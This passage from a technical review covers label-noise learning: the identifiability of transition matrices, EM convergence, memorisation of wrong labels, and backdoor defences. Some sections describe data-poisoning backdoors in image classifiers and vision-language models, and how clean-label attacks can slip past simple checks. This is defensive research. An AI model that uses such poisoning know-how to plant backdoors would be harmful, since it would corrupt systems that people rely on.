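Most newer defences do not use EM. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a small side network during training to absorb the backdoor, so that the main network is less likely to learn it. VIBE's noise model is also meant to absorb the trigger's effect, but unlike VIBE, this defence has no hidden label and computes no posterior. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* returns to training on a selected subset of the data.

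Large vision-language models offer another source of evidence about the true class. Xu and colleagues' 2025 defence flags an image if its recorded label is implausible according to CLIP, a public model trained on pairs of images and text. It also flags images that a network trained on the suspect data learns unusually easily, which catches clean-label attacks. The defence then uses the flagged images to unlearn the backdoor. The average ASR over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.2%, and the defence ran in under three minutes. CLIP's output has much the same role as the classifier's probability in an E-step, but it comes from outside the poisoned dataset, and the defence applies thresholds to it instead of computing a posterior.

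*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026), by the same group, leaves the poisoned classifier as it is and checks its predictions against a vision-language model at test time. This needs no training data but requires running a second model on every input.

The closest thing to a direct successor is *BYORn*, a 2026 defence that Sabolić co-wrote for fine-tuning vision-language models. These models answer in free text, and an attacker can poison the answers in the fine-tuning set. *BYORn* looks for answers that are implausible under a pretrained model, given the image and the question, and replaces them during training with answers that the model generates. According to its abstract, this improves robustness, including under adaptive attacks, while preserving performance on clean tasks.

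Replacing a doubtful target with the model's own guess resembles hard EM, but neither EM nor a posterior over hidden answers appears in the abstract. An exact E-step would be impractical because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, whereas a classifier only has to sum over $K$ classes. *BYORn* instead justifies its training gradient with an upper bound on the expected loss over clean data, whereas VIBE's lower bound is on the probability of the corrupted labels.

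## When do the corrupted data determine the clean labels?

With enough data, we can learn $p(y|x)$, the probability of each recorded label for each input, as accurately as we like. But this doesn't determine $p(l|x)$, the probability of each clean label. The noise model connects the two, and if we don't know it, different pairs of classifier and noise model can predict the recorded labels equally well. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. Without further assumptions, neither the classifier nor the noise model is identifiable. EM only maximises the likelihood, so it can't distinguish between solutions that share the maximum.

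### Different classifiers, same likelihood

Start with class-conditional noise, and write the classifier's output for one input as a row of probabilities $p(x)$. The probabilities of the recorded labels are then the row $p(x)\,T$. If $T$ is the product of two transition matrices $U$ and $V$,

$$p(x)\,T = p(x)\,(UV) = \big(p(x)\,U\big)\,V.$$

So a classifier that outputs $p(x)\,U$, together with the noise matrix $V$, predicts the recorded labels exactly as well as the true pair does. The classifier's outputs then include part of the annotators' error. If there is any noise, at least one such alternative always exists. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021) point out in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* that one can set $U = T$ and let $V$ be the identity, which gives a classifier that predicts the recorded labels. There may be infinitely many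 others.

For example, if annotators label 80% of cats and 80% of dogs correctly, their matrix factorises as

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.875&0.125\\0.125&0.875\end{pmatrix}.$$

Take photograph A, which shows a cat with probability 0.9, and photograph B, with probability 0.3. All four of these models predict the label "cat" with probability 0.74 for A and 0.38 for B:

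| Model | Share of correct labels | $p$(cat) for A | $p$(cat) for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True classifier and noise | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Some noise in the classifier | 0.875 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| All noise in the classifier | 1 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Classes swapped | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the model classifies cats as dogs and gives annotators an error rate above one half. With ten classes, there are more than 3.6 million ways to rename them, all with the same likelihood.

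In the two middle rows, the right class still has the higher probability for both photographs, because this noise is symmetric and only pulls the probabilities towards one half. Uneven noise can change which class has the higher probability, as with the blurred dog in the first section, which a classifier trained on the recorded labels mistook for a cat.

Zhang, Tian and Li construct the same ambiguity from the images instead of the labels. Suppose a fifth of the pictures labelled "cat" are dogs, and a fifth of those labelled "dog" are cats. Now redefine "dog" as a category in which one picture in ten shows a cat. The pictures labelled "dog" then consist of 11% cats and 89% redefined dogs, and the pictures labelled "cat" of 78% cats and 22% redefined dogs. Neither collection of pictures has changed. (The published example reproduces only one of its two collections. Stating it in shares of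 each collection, as here, fixes that.)

### Ruling out swapped classes

A *dominant diagonal* means that each class keeps its own label more often than it receives any other: $T[l,l] > T[l,y]$ for every $y \neq l$. Swapping classes moves the largest entries off the diagonal, so only one naming of the classes meets the condition. The condition excludes only the last row of the table.

The assumption is usually reasonable for annotators' mistakes. It fails if an attacker relabels 60% of the dogs as cats, because the most common label for a dog is then "cat".

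### Inputs whose class is certain

An *anchor point* for class $l$ is an input that belongs to $l$ with probability one. For such an input, only the term for $l$ remains in the sum over classes, so $p(y|x) = T[l,y]$, and the label probabilities give row $l$ of $T$. In the example, a photograph that certainly shows a cat gets the label "cat" 80% of the time. If every class has an anchor point, the two middle rows of the table are impossible, because their classifiers never give any input a probability above 0.9 or 0.8.

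We don't have to know beforehand which images are the anchors. Patrini and colleagues took the input with the highest estimated probability of the label "cat" as the anchor for cats. This works only if the label "cat" is more common on cats than on any other class. With more than two classes, that condition can fail even if each class keeps its own label more often than it gets any other. For example, if 45% of cats and 48% of dogs are labelled "cat", the search returns a dog.

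The search also goes wrong if no image's true class is certain. Suppose the true probability of "cat" never exceeds 0.9 or falls below 0.1. The probability of the noisy label "cat" then lies between 0.26 and 0.74, so the search returns 0.74 for $T[\text{cat},\text{cat}]$ instead of the correct 0.8. The corrected classifier becomes overconfident, giving "cat" a probability of 1 for images where it should be 0.9.

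Even when anchors exist, the estimate relies on a network's output at a single input. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama warn that networks trained on noisy labels tend to be overconfident, and may give a label a probability that no input could have under the true $T$. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) adds that estimating such a probability at one point can require a huge amount of data. The best possible error shrinks as $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the probabilities are. With $\alpha = 1$ and only ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data.

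### The smallest matrix that fits

Every row $p(x)\,T$ is a weighted average of the rows of $T$, so with two classes the probability of the label "cat" lies between $T[\text{dog},\text{cat}]$ and $T[\text{cat},\text{cat}]$. The true matrix in the example allows 0.2 to 0.8, the second model allows 0.125 to 0.875, and the identity matrix allows 0 to 1. If this probability reaches both 0.2 and 0.8 in the data, the true matrix is the one with the narrowest range that covers them.

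With three classes the rows of $T$ are the corners of a triangle that encloses all the predictions, and with more classes they form a higher-dimensional version of it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, look for the smallest such shape by adding a penalty to the forward-correction loss:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln\sum_l T[l,y^i]\,p(l|x^i) \;+\; w\,\ln\det T.$$

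The determinant measures the volume, and $w$ sets the weight of the penalty. A large $w$ can shrink the matrix further than is consistent with the data, because $\ln\det T$ has no lower limit.

Their condition for a unique answer is that the clean-class probabilities are *sufficiently scattered*. For three classes, all possible class probabilities form a triangle, with certainty of each class at a corner. The shape formed by joining the outermost points for the actual inputs must cover the circle that just fits inside this triangle, and no rotated copy of the triangle may contain all the points. Anchor points satisfy this condition but aren't necessary. Images in which one class has probability 0.7, another 0.3 and the third zero are enough, provided all six arrangements occur.

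If the images are more ambiguous, with splits no more extreme than 60–40, the predictions are no longer sufficiently scattered. When each class keeps its label 70% of the time and the errors are symmetric, all the predictions also fit inside a triangle that is turned almost upside down and has less than two thirds of the true triangle's area. Minimising the volume then doesn't recover the true matrix. With only two classes, being sufficiently scattered is the same as having anchor points, so this weaker condition helps only when there are three or more classes.

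In *A Holistic View of Label Noise Transition Matrix in Deep Learning*, Lin, Pi and colleagues describe estimators with and without anchor points as versions of this same search for the smallest enclosing matrix.

### The cleanest predictions

Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama put the preference on the classifier instead of on $T$. They measure the distance between two predictions by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. Multiplying both predictions by a transition matrix can reduce this distance but never increase it. The predictions $p(x)\,U$ of a wrong classifier are therefore never further apart than the true predictions $p(x)$.

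For photographs A and B, the distance is 0.60 with the true classifier, 0.48 if the classifier absorbs some of the noise and 0.36 if it absorbs all of it. The method adds a reward for this distance to the usual loss, which favours the classifier that absorbs the least noise among those that fit equally well. The swapped model also has a distance of 0.60, so the reward cannot rule it out and the assumption of a dominant diagonal is still necessary.

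With two classes, this amounts to minimising volume. The distance between predictions times the determinant of $T$ is 0.36 in each of the first three rows, so increasing one reduces the other. The consistency proof assumes that anchor points exist. Without them, both approaches can fail in the same way, by selecting a classifier that is more certain than the true class probabilities justify. If no photograph's class is more than 90% certain, they still select a classifier that is 100% certain about some photographs, and count the extra ambiguity as annotator error.

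VIBE's sharpened posteriors may act as a cruder preference of this kind, since they also push the classifier towards certainty.

### Three independent labels

Collecting more labels per input is a more direct remedy. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) shows that three labels per input are necessary and sufficient to determine $T(x)$, apart from the naming of the classes. The labels must be independent given the true class, come from the same noise process, and be informative, which here means that $T(x)$ is invertible.

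We can see why by counting unknowns. With two classes, one image has three: its probability of being a cat, and the rates at which cats and dogs get the label "cat". One label per annotator, from many annotators, gives just one known number, the share who say "cat". Pairs of labels give two numbers, and triples give three. Here are two models that pairs cannot separate:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
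| Probability that the image is a cat | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cats labelled "cat" | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Dogs labelled "cat" | 0.3 | 0 |
| One label is "cat" | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Two labels are both "cat" | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Three labels are all "cat" | 0.378 | 0.338 |

The general proof uses a theorem by Kruskal from the 1970s. The *Kruskal rank* of a matrix is the largest number $r$ such that every set of $r$ rows is linearly independent. For $m$ labels whose matrices are $M_1,\dots,M_m$, the theorem guarantees uniqueness if

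$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{Kr}(M_j) \ge 2K + m - 1.$$

Three labels with the same invertible $K \times K$ matrix have a total rank of $3K$, which is at least $2K+2$ when there are two or more classes.

The theorem also requires every class to have a positive probability. If an image is certain to show a cat, we can't learn how annotators would have labelled a dog from its labels, however many there are. Independence matters as much as the number of labels. In *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023), each image has several tags, which help to identify one another's errors. Three tags are enough to identify the errors in one of them if the other two are independent given its true value, but not if they are dependent. The same problem arises when annotators all mistake the same dark silhouette for a cat, because their errors are then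 dependent.

Most training sets have only one label per image, so researchers look for substitutes for additional labels. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) uses the labels of an image's two nearest neighbours and estimates $T$ from how often each single label, pair and triple of labels occurs. The neighbours need to share the image's true class and noise rates. Liu and colleagues cite measurements in which more than 99% of images shared their class with both neighbours with features learned from clean labels, but about 80% did with features learned from noisy ones.

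Features can also replace the missing labels. Liu and colleagues prove that a single label is enough when a group of images shares one $T$ and there are at least $K$ informative features that are independent given the class. Real features are unlikely to be exactly independent, but better ones still improve the estimate of $T$. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, features learned without labels reduced its error by about 70% compared with features trained on the noisy labels.

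### Noise that can differ at every input

If every input has its own noise matrix, there are far more unknowns than equations. With ten classes, each input has 9 unknown class probabilities and 90 unknown noise rates, but the data give only 9 label probabilities.

Almost any classifier will do, even if the noise model doesn't ignore the clean class as it did in the earlier example. Suppose the label "cat" has probability $r$ for some image, strictly between zero and one. Choose any other value $c$ for the probability that it shows a cat, and a small positive number $\delta$. Then set

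$$T(x)[\text{cat},\text{cat}] = r + \delta(1-c), \qquad T(x)[\text{dog},\text{cat}] = r - \delta c.$$

Averaging these with weights $c$ and $1-c$ gives $r$ again. For photograph A, where $r = 0.74$, a classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.2 fits perfectly if annotators label cats "cat" 82% of the time and dogs "cat" 72% of the time. Li, Xia and colleagues describe a similar construction, although the noise rates in their formula don't add up to one.

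*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* requires the two error rates to add up to less than one at every input. This solution meets that condition, since its rates are 18% and 72%, which add up to 90%. Requiring a dominant diagonal at every input narrows the range. If dogs get the label "cat" less than half the time, the probability that photograph A is a cat must be above 0.48, but it could still be anything from there up to 1.

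A range for the noise rates is sometimes enough to determine an image's most probable class, which is all that Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022) look for in *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*. They assume a known upper limit $\rho_{\max}$, below one, on how often images of other classes receive any given label. If a label's probability exceeds $(1+\rho_{\max})/2$, its class is certainly the most probable one. With a limit of 0.4 the threshold is 0.7, so photograph A's most probable class is "cat". But images of other classes always receive the target label when they carry a backdoor trigger, so the limit would have to be 1. The threshold would then also be 1, and no label's probability could exceed it.

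Another approach assumes that similar images have similar noise. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) penalise differences between the transition matrices of neighbouring images with the same recorded label. They argue that unlimited data should then determine $T(x)$. But smoothness alone can't be enough, because an identity matrix for every image is perfectly smooth and fits the data as well as the true $T(x)$ does. Their method also selects examples whose labels are probably correct and learns $T(x)$ from them, and this selection must supply the missing information.

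*MIND* (2026) assumes that each $T(x)$ is a mixture of a few basic matrices. Its proof requires each basic matrix to have a region of the feature space where it alone applies, so that the method can identify the matrices separately and then work out the mixtures elsewhere. The network has to learn features that produce such regions, and it is hard to verify that it has done so without clean labels.

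### Relabelled dogs or unusual cats?

A backdoor makes the ambiguity concrete. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 dogs, and the 100 with a yellow square are labelled "cat". Perhaps an attacker relabelled them. Or perhaps every label is correct, and animals with yellow squares are an unusual kind of cat. The likelihood can favour either account, depending on which parts of the model can respond to the square. Here is the highest log-likelihood that each account can reach on these images:

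| What can respond to the square | An attacker relabelled them | Every label is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and noise model | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier only | −325 | 0 |
| Noise model only | 0 | −325 |
| Neither | −325 | −325 |

When both the classifier and the noise model can respond to the square, both accounts fit the data perfectly. With a fixed transition matrix and a flexible classifier, the wrong account fits much better, because the matrix can only give every dog the same 10% chance of being labelled "cat", while the classifier can pick out the 100 mislabelled images. A simple noise model therefore doesn't protect against the attack by itself. The likelihood favours the correct account only when the noise model can respond to the square and the classifier has to treat dogs with and without it alike.

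If neither can respond to the square, the classifier may give all 1,000 a 100% chance of being dogs, with the cat labels explained by noise, or give each a 10% chance of being a cat, with no noise. The factorised matrix has the same ambiguity, and a preference for clean predictions can resolve it.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) prove in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions, no defence can tell a backdoor from a natural feature, which is the general limit mentioned in the first section. A defence may therefore miss a backdoor or mistake a natural feature for one. Similarly, hairless cats may look more like small dogs than like other cats, so a method that corrects labels by appearance could relabel them all as dogs.

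### What can break the tie

Features that group images by content impose the restriction in the third row of the table. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), the paper that introduced DBD, found that poisoned images cluster together when a network learns its features from the labels, but spread out when it learns them without labels. A poisoned dog image then lies near other dogs, whose correct labels count against "cat". This fails if the trigger dominates the features, as in the attacks on VIBE's pre-training, and it works against the hairless cats. It also gives little protection against poisoned images that resemble ordinary members of their recorded class. Abbasi and colleagues note that clean-label attacks often place their images on or near the legitimate data in feature space, which defeats simple checks for mismatched labels.

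Known class proportions can also help, but they don't identify which images are mislabelled, and some attacks leave them unchanged. They also don't make a fixed $T$ identifiable. If 80% of the images are cats and the rest are dogs, a classifier that moves 5% of the cats' probability to "dog" and 20% of the dogs' probability to "cat" still has the right totals.

Restricting the noise model helps when the restriction matches how the labels went wrong. With a backdoor, a single matrix can't be close to the right one for both ordinary and triggered images. For ten classes, the two correct matrices are 4.24 apart, measured by the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries, so the distances from any single matrix to these two add up to at least 4.24. Liu and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound for any two groups that share one estimated matrix. A noise model that learns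 the groups avoids this error but brings back the tie in the first row of the table, unless something else restricts the classifier.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and they use this assumption to derive a detection algorithm with guarantees. The assumption fails if the trigger is weak or if a natural feature is stronger.

Fresh labels are the most reliable way to settle the question when someone can afford them. A few people who look at a sample of the suspicious images can usually tell whether they show dogs. The attacker has no influence over their answers, but may have changed the labels of neighbouring images. If an image's two nearest neighbours also have yellow squares, all three are labelled "cat", and the agreement looks like evidence that the labels are correct.

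### Estimating the matrix from regions instead of points

In September 2026, de Juan and colleagues published what they believe is the first estimator of $T$ with an error bound for finite datasets. It replaces the single anchor point with a region. For each class $l$, a binary classifier learns to accept images so that as many of the accepted ones as possible have the recorded label $l$. It must accept at least a minimum share of all images. The estimate of $T[l,y]$ is the share with recorded label $y$ among the held-out images accepted for class $l$.

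With probability at least $1-\delta$, every entry in the row for class $l$ is within

$$\frac{2\,(R+\varepsilon)}{T[l,l]-\max_{k\neq l}T[k,l]} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(K/\delta)}{m}}$$

of its true value. Here $m$ is the number of accepted images, $R$ is the smallest share of other classes that any region of the required size could contain, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the learned region falls short of the best one for the recorded labels. Take ten classes with 20% symmetric noise, 1,000 accepted images and $\delta = 0.05$. If $R$ is 2% and the search is perfect, the bound is about 0.05 for the impurity plus 0.10 for chance. More data reduces the second part but not the first, unless smaller and purer regions are available.

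The method needs class-conditional noise, and each label must be most common on its own class. It also needs regions that consist almost entirely of one class. Without such regions, the impurity remains, but the bound gives the most damage it can do. In tests on images of letters and handwritten digits, the error kept falling as the dataset grew, while that of the anchor-point method levelled off. The method has to solve separate binary problems for every class, and de Juan and colleagues expect it to perform poorly on rare classes.

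A backdoor could badly distort the method's estimate of the label noise. Suppose annotators label 90% of real cats correctly, but every dog with a yellow square is labelled "cat". The images with squares then form the region with the purest "cat" labels. If that region meets the minimum size, the method may use those dogs as its reference examples of cats and estimate that annotators never mislabel a cat. The bound doesn't cover this case, because the noise depends on the input.

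### Restricting the shape of the classifier

Zhang, Tian and Li (March 2026) make the model identifiable by restricting the classifier. They study *Neyman–Pearson* classification, which limits one kind of error and minimises the others. A hospital might require that the classifier miss at most 5% of malignant tumours, even if that means more false alarms. Enforcing such a limit requires accurate class probabilities and proportions, so a classifier that usually picks the right class isn't enough.

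They assume that the distribution of inputs in each class $k$ is related to that of a reference class 0 by

$$\frac{dP_k}{dP_0}(x) = \exp\big(\gamma_k + \beta_k\cdot g(x)\big),$$

where $g(x)$ is a fixed set of features and $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are parameters to estimate. The reference distribution itself can have any shape. This is equivalent to a softmax classifier whose scores are linear in the features.

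The restriction rules out the alternatives given at the start of this section. Moving noise into the cat-and-dog classifier turned a probability $p$ into $0.1 + 0.8p$, which can't go below 0.1 or above 0.9. A logistic curve approaches 0 and 1 as its input varies, so it can't have these limits. If the label probabilities level off short of 0 or 1, only annotator noise can explain it under this model.

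The answer is unique only if the noise is class-conditional, the classes have different coefficients $\beta_k$, and no feature is a linear combination of the others. The matrix of true-class shares within each recorded label must also be invertible, and its inverse must satisfy further constraints that rule out swapped classes. Under these conditions, the maximum-likelihood estimates converge to the true values, with errors that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The EM algorithm described earlier computes these estimates, but it may stop at a local maximum even when the answer is unique.

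In the two-class case, the error rate can exceed its limit by at most a term that also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A hospital with little data might therefore need to set its limit below 5% to be safe. An earlier method keeps the rate below the limit with high probability, but it requires prior knowledge of the noise.

All of this depends on the linear form being correct. Suppose even the clearest scans are ambiguous one time in ten, so the true probability levels off at 0.9. The model can't represent that limit as a property of the scans, so it would count the ambiguity as annotator error, making the classifier overconfident.

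For images, Zhang, Tian and Li suggest taking $g(x)$ from a pretrained network. VIBE with frozen features and a fixed table is fairly close to this setting, but a trigger still violates the assumption of class-conditional noise unless it leaves the features unchanged. The guarantee does not apply if training can change the features, because a flexible enough network can produce the floor and ceiling that a logistic curve on fixed features cannot.

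## When does training reach the right answer, and when does it memorise the corrupted labels?

Even when the data allow only one answer, training can miss it in two ways. EM may stop at parameters where the likelihood is flat but not at its highest, or it may raise the likelihood of a finite training set so far that the network memorises the wrong labels. More starting points and a better optimiser help EM avoid stopping at poor parameters, but they make memorisation worse.

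### What the convergence theorems guarantee

*On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm* (Wu, 1983) proves the standard results. For a broad class of models (curved exponential families) with parameters confined to a closed, bounded region, EM can converge only to stationary points of the likelihood. If the likelihood has a single peak and meets a differentiability condition, EM converges to that peak.

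When the noise rates are known, the log-likelihood for the earlier cluster of 100 look-alike cats is a concave function of $p$, the probability of "cat". It has a single peak, so EM reaches the same answer from every start strictly between 0 and 1. When EM also has to learn $T$, swapping the two classes gives a second peak.

A stationary point can be a saddle point or even a local minimum instead of a peak, as Vaida (2005) notes in *Parameter Convergence for EM and MM Algorithms*. His example estimates a correlation from twelve pairs of numbers, eight of which lack their second value. The likelihood has two equally high peaks, at correlations of 0.58 and −0.58, and a saddle point at zero. EM converges to the peak with the same sign as the starting correlation, but if it starts at exactly zero, it stays there.

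The same can happen with noisy labels. Suppose the classifier starts at 50–50 on every image and both rows of $T$ equal the overall shares of the recorded labels. The recorded label then gives no evidence for either class, so every $q$ is 50–50 and both M-steps return the values they started from. If $T$ starts with 0.8 on its diagonal, the first $q$ gives more weight to the recorded label and learning begins. If the diagonal starts at 0.2, EM moves towards the solution with the classes swapped.

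EM can do badly from random starts even under ideal conditions. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proves that, for mixtures of three or more bell curves, the likelihood can have local peaks arbitrarily worse than the best one, even when the curves are well separated, equally common and round, and the data are unlimited. The chance that randomly started EM avoids bad solutions shrinks exponentially as the number of curves grows. Noisy labels should be an easier problem, because the recorded labels link each hidden class to a name from the start.

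### How close is close enough?

Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu (2014), in *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm*, worked out when a good start is enough. Let $\theta^*$ be parameters that maximise the likelihood with unlimited data, and let $M(\theta)$ be the result of one round of EM from $\theta$. Write $J(\theta'|\theta)$ for the M-step objective at $\theta'$ when the soft labels come from $\theta$. They assume two things within a distance $r$ of $\theta^*$:

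- With soft labels from $\theta^*$, the objective curves downwards in every direction, with curvature at least $\alpha$.
- Computing the soft labels from $\theta$ instead of $\theta^*$ changes the gradient of $J$, measured at $M(\theta)$, by at most $\gamma$ times the distance between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

If $\gamma$ is smaller than $\alpha$, each round multiplies the distance to $\theta^*$ by at most $\kappa = \gamma/\alpha$. With a finite dataset, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference, anywhere in that region, between an update from the data and an update from unlimited data. If $\varepsilon \le (1-\kappa)\,r$, then

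$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\| \;\le\; \kappa^t\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\| + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\kappa}.$$

The first term shrinks with every round, and the second is the error that remains because the data are limited. Balakrishnan and colleagues prove a similar result when gradient steps replace the full M-step.

If half the pictures in a cluster of look-alikes really show cats, and annotators are right with probability $a$ on both classes, the factor $\kappa$ is $4a(1-a)$ near the correct $p$ of 0.5. It is 0.19 when annotators are right 95% of the time, 0.64 at 80% and 0.96 at 60%, so at 60% each round removes only 4% of the error.

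With 100 pictures and $a = 0.8$, chance variation in the labels typically shifts an update by 0.03. This leaves an error of about $0.03/0.36 = 0.08$, which is also the sampling error of the maximum-likelihood estimate.

If every picture in the cluster shows a cat, the correct $p$ is 1 and the factor rises to 1, so the theorem no longer applies. EM still converges, but it takes ten rounds to reach 0.95 and about eighty more to reach 0.995. *Convergence of the EM algorithm via proximal techniques* covers slow cases like this with a worst-case bound in which the error shrinks as a power of the number of rounds. Most photographs clearly belong to one class, so slow convergence is probably common with image labels.

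A deep network violates both of the theorem's main requirements. In a network with ReLU units (which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise), doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. The objective is flat in that direction, so no positive $\alpha$ exists.

A network that can fit each image separately can memorise the labels, and for the same reason it also violates the condition on $\varepsilon$. It treats each image as its own cluster, so a single label shifts the update by 0.3 even when $p$ is correct. The theorem allows a shift of at most $0.36 \times 0.5 = 0.18$ in this example, so its guarantee does not apply.

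*Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM* (Fruytier, Mokhtari and Sanghavi, 2024) provides the closest theory for a model of this form. A mixture of experts has a gating function that chooses among several predictors. Here the classifier is the gating function, and the rows of the noise model are the predictors. The paper gives conditions for fast local convergence and, for two linear or logistic experts, guarantees that depend on the signal-to-noise ratio. In its small experiments, EM converged faster than gradient descent and reached higher accuracy. These results are encouraging for a simple classifier on fixed features, but they don't cover a deep one.

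In practice, people choose a sensible starting point, such as a $T$ with a large diagonal and features learned without labels. Sabolić and colleagues say they pretrain because of the risk of reaching a poor stationary point. The theory supports this approach in general, but nobody can compute the radius $r$ for a ResNet and check that the starting point lies within it.

### A wrong label can win under the correct matrix

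Memorisation needs no bad luck in the optimisation. Return to the photograph of a cat labelled "dog". Even with the correct noise rates, $P(\text{dog}|\text{cat}) = 0.2$ and $P(\text{dog}|\text{dog}) = 0.8$, refitting this image alone takes its probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.03 in four rounds:

| Rounds completed | $p$(cat) | Probability of the label "dog" | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
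| 0 | 0.90 | 0.26 | −1.35 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.38 | −0.96 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.58 | −0.54 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.73 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.78 | −0.25 |

The log-likelihood rises in every round, as it should, and approaches its maximum of $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$ as the classifier becomes certain of the wrong class, because that class best fits the one label available. Restarting from several points and keeping the run with the highest training likelihood would select the run that had memorised the most.

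### Forward correction with the true matrix

Forward correction can end up no more accurate than uncorrected training even when it is given the true matrix $T$. Feng and colleagues showed this by training a standard image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 800 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 120 in their ordinary runs. Accuracy peaked early, above that of uncorrected training, then fell until the two were equally poor. Researchers had often blamed the disappointing results of noise correction on poor estimates of $T$, but those cannot explain this decline.

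Their explanation is the memorised solution described earlier. A network that can fit each image separately ends up fully confident in the class most likely to have produced the recorded label:

$$k^*(y) = \arg\max_k T[k,y].$$

A classifier flexible enough to fit each training example separately will predict the class most likely to have produced the recorded label. Under symmetric noise, this is always the recorded class, provided correct labels are more common than any particular error. Training with or without noise correction therefore leads to the same predictions on the training examples, and these are right about as often as the labels are.

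With uneven noise, the memorised solution can be stranger. Feng and colleagues give this matrix, in which every class keeps its own label more often than it receives any other:

| Clean label | Recorded as bird | Recorded as dog | Recorded as cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| cat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The largest entry in the "dog" column is for birds, and the largest in the "cat" column is for dogs. The memorising network therefore predicts bird for every example labelled "dog" and dog for every example labelled "cat". It gets every cat wrong because it never predicts cat, yet if the three classes are equally common, it is right 43% of the time, against 41% for copying the labels.

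Gradient descent may stall where exact EM would keep making progress, because the softmax gradient almost vanishes once the network is nearly certain of the recorded class. For an image labelled "dog" to which the network assigns probabilities of 0.99 for "dog" and 0.01 for "bird", the gradient on the "bird" score is only about −0.001. Each round of exact EM would multiply the odds of "bird" by 1.125, reaching even odds after 39 rounds. Memorising corrupted labels can therefore leave a network stuck at a poor solution.

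Feng and colleagues don't discuss EM, but their analysis applies directly to it because minimising the forward-correction loss maximises the same log-likelihood that EM maximises. Both methods therefore have the same memorised optimum. The argument also allows a different $T(x)$ for every input, so even a perfect image-dependent noise model would not prevent memorisation.

Assuming a separate problem for each input is extreme, since real networks share parameters across images. A toy model shows how sharing can produce an early peak followed by a fall. Suppose each of the 100 look-alike cats has one feature common to them all and an equally strong private feature that no other image has. Eighty are labelled "cat" and twenty "dog". At $p = 0.5$, the combined pull on the shared feature is 60 times the pull on any private feature, so the network mostly learns that these animals are cats. At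 $p = 0.9$, the pull on the shared feature is only 8 times the pull on a mislabelled image's private feature, and the ratio falls towards zero as $p$ approaches 1. From then on, most of what the network has left to learn is the individual wrong labels.

### Remedies and where they lose

Feng and colleagues tried to hold forward correction near its early peak with pretrained features and *mixup*, which trains on weighted averages of two images and averages their labels in the same proportions. One version freezes the pretrained features and trains only a linear classifier on them. The other continues to train the whole network. This table compares their test accuracies, in percent, with those of DivideMix, the strong sample-selection method from the earlier comparison:

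| Data and noise | Cross-entropy | Forward correction | Mixup alone | Frozen features, corrected | Full network, corrected | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 86.8 | 86.8 | 95.6 | 88.1 | 95.6 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 79.4 | 79.8 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 62.9 | 63.3 | 71.6 | 85.6 | 78.5 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% symmetric | 42.7 | 42.9 | 52.2 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 76.0 |
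| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 85.0 | 87.2 | – | 80.2 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 62.0 | 61.5 | 67.8 | 60.5 | 73.1 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 46.7 | 46.6 | 57.3 | 58.6 | 64.9 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 19.9 | 19.9 | 30.8 | 52.7 | 50.1 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% symmetric | 10.1 | 10.2 | 14.6 | 44.1 | 16.2 | 31.5 |
| Clothing1M | 69.0 | 69.8 | 71.3 | 61.9 | 72.2 | 74.8 |

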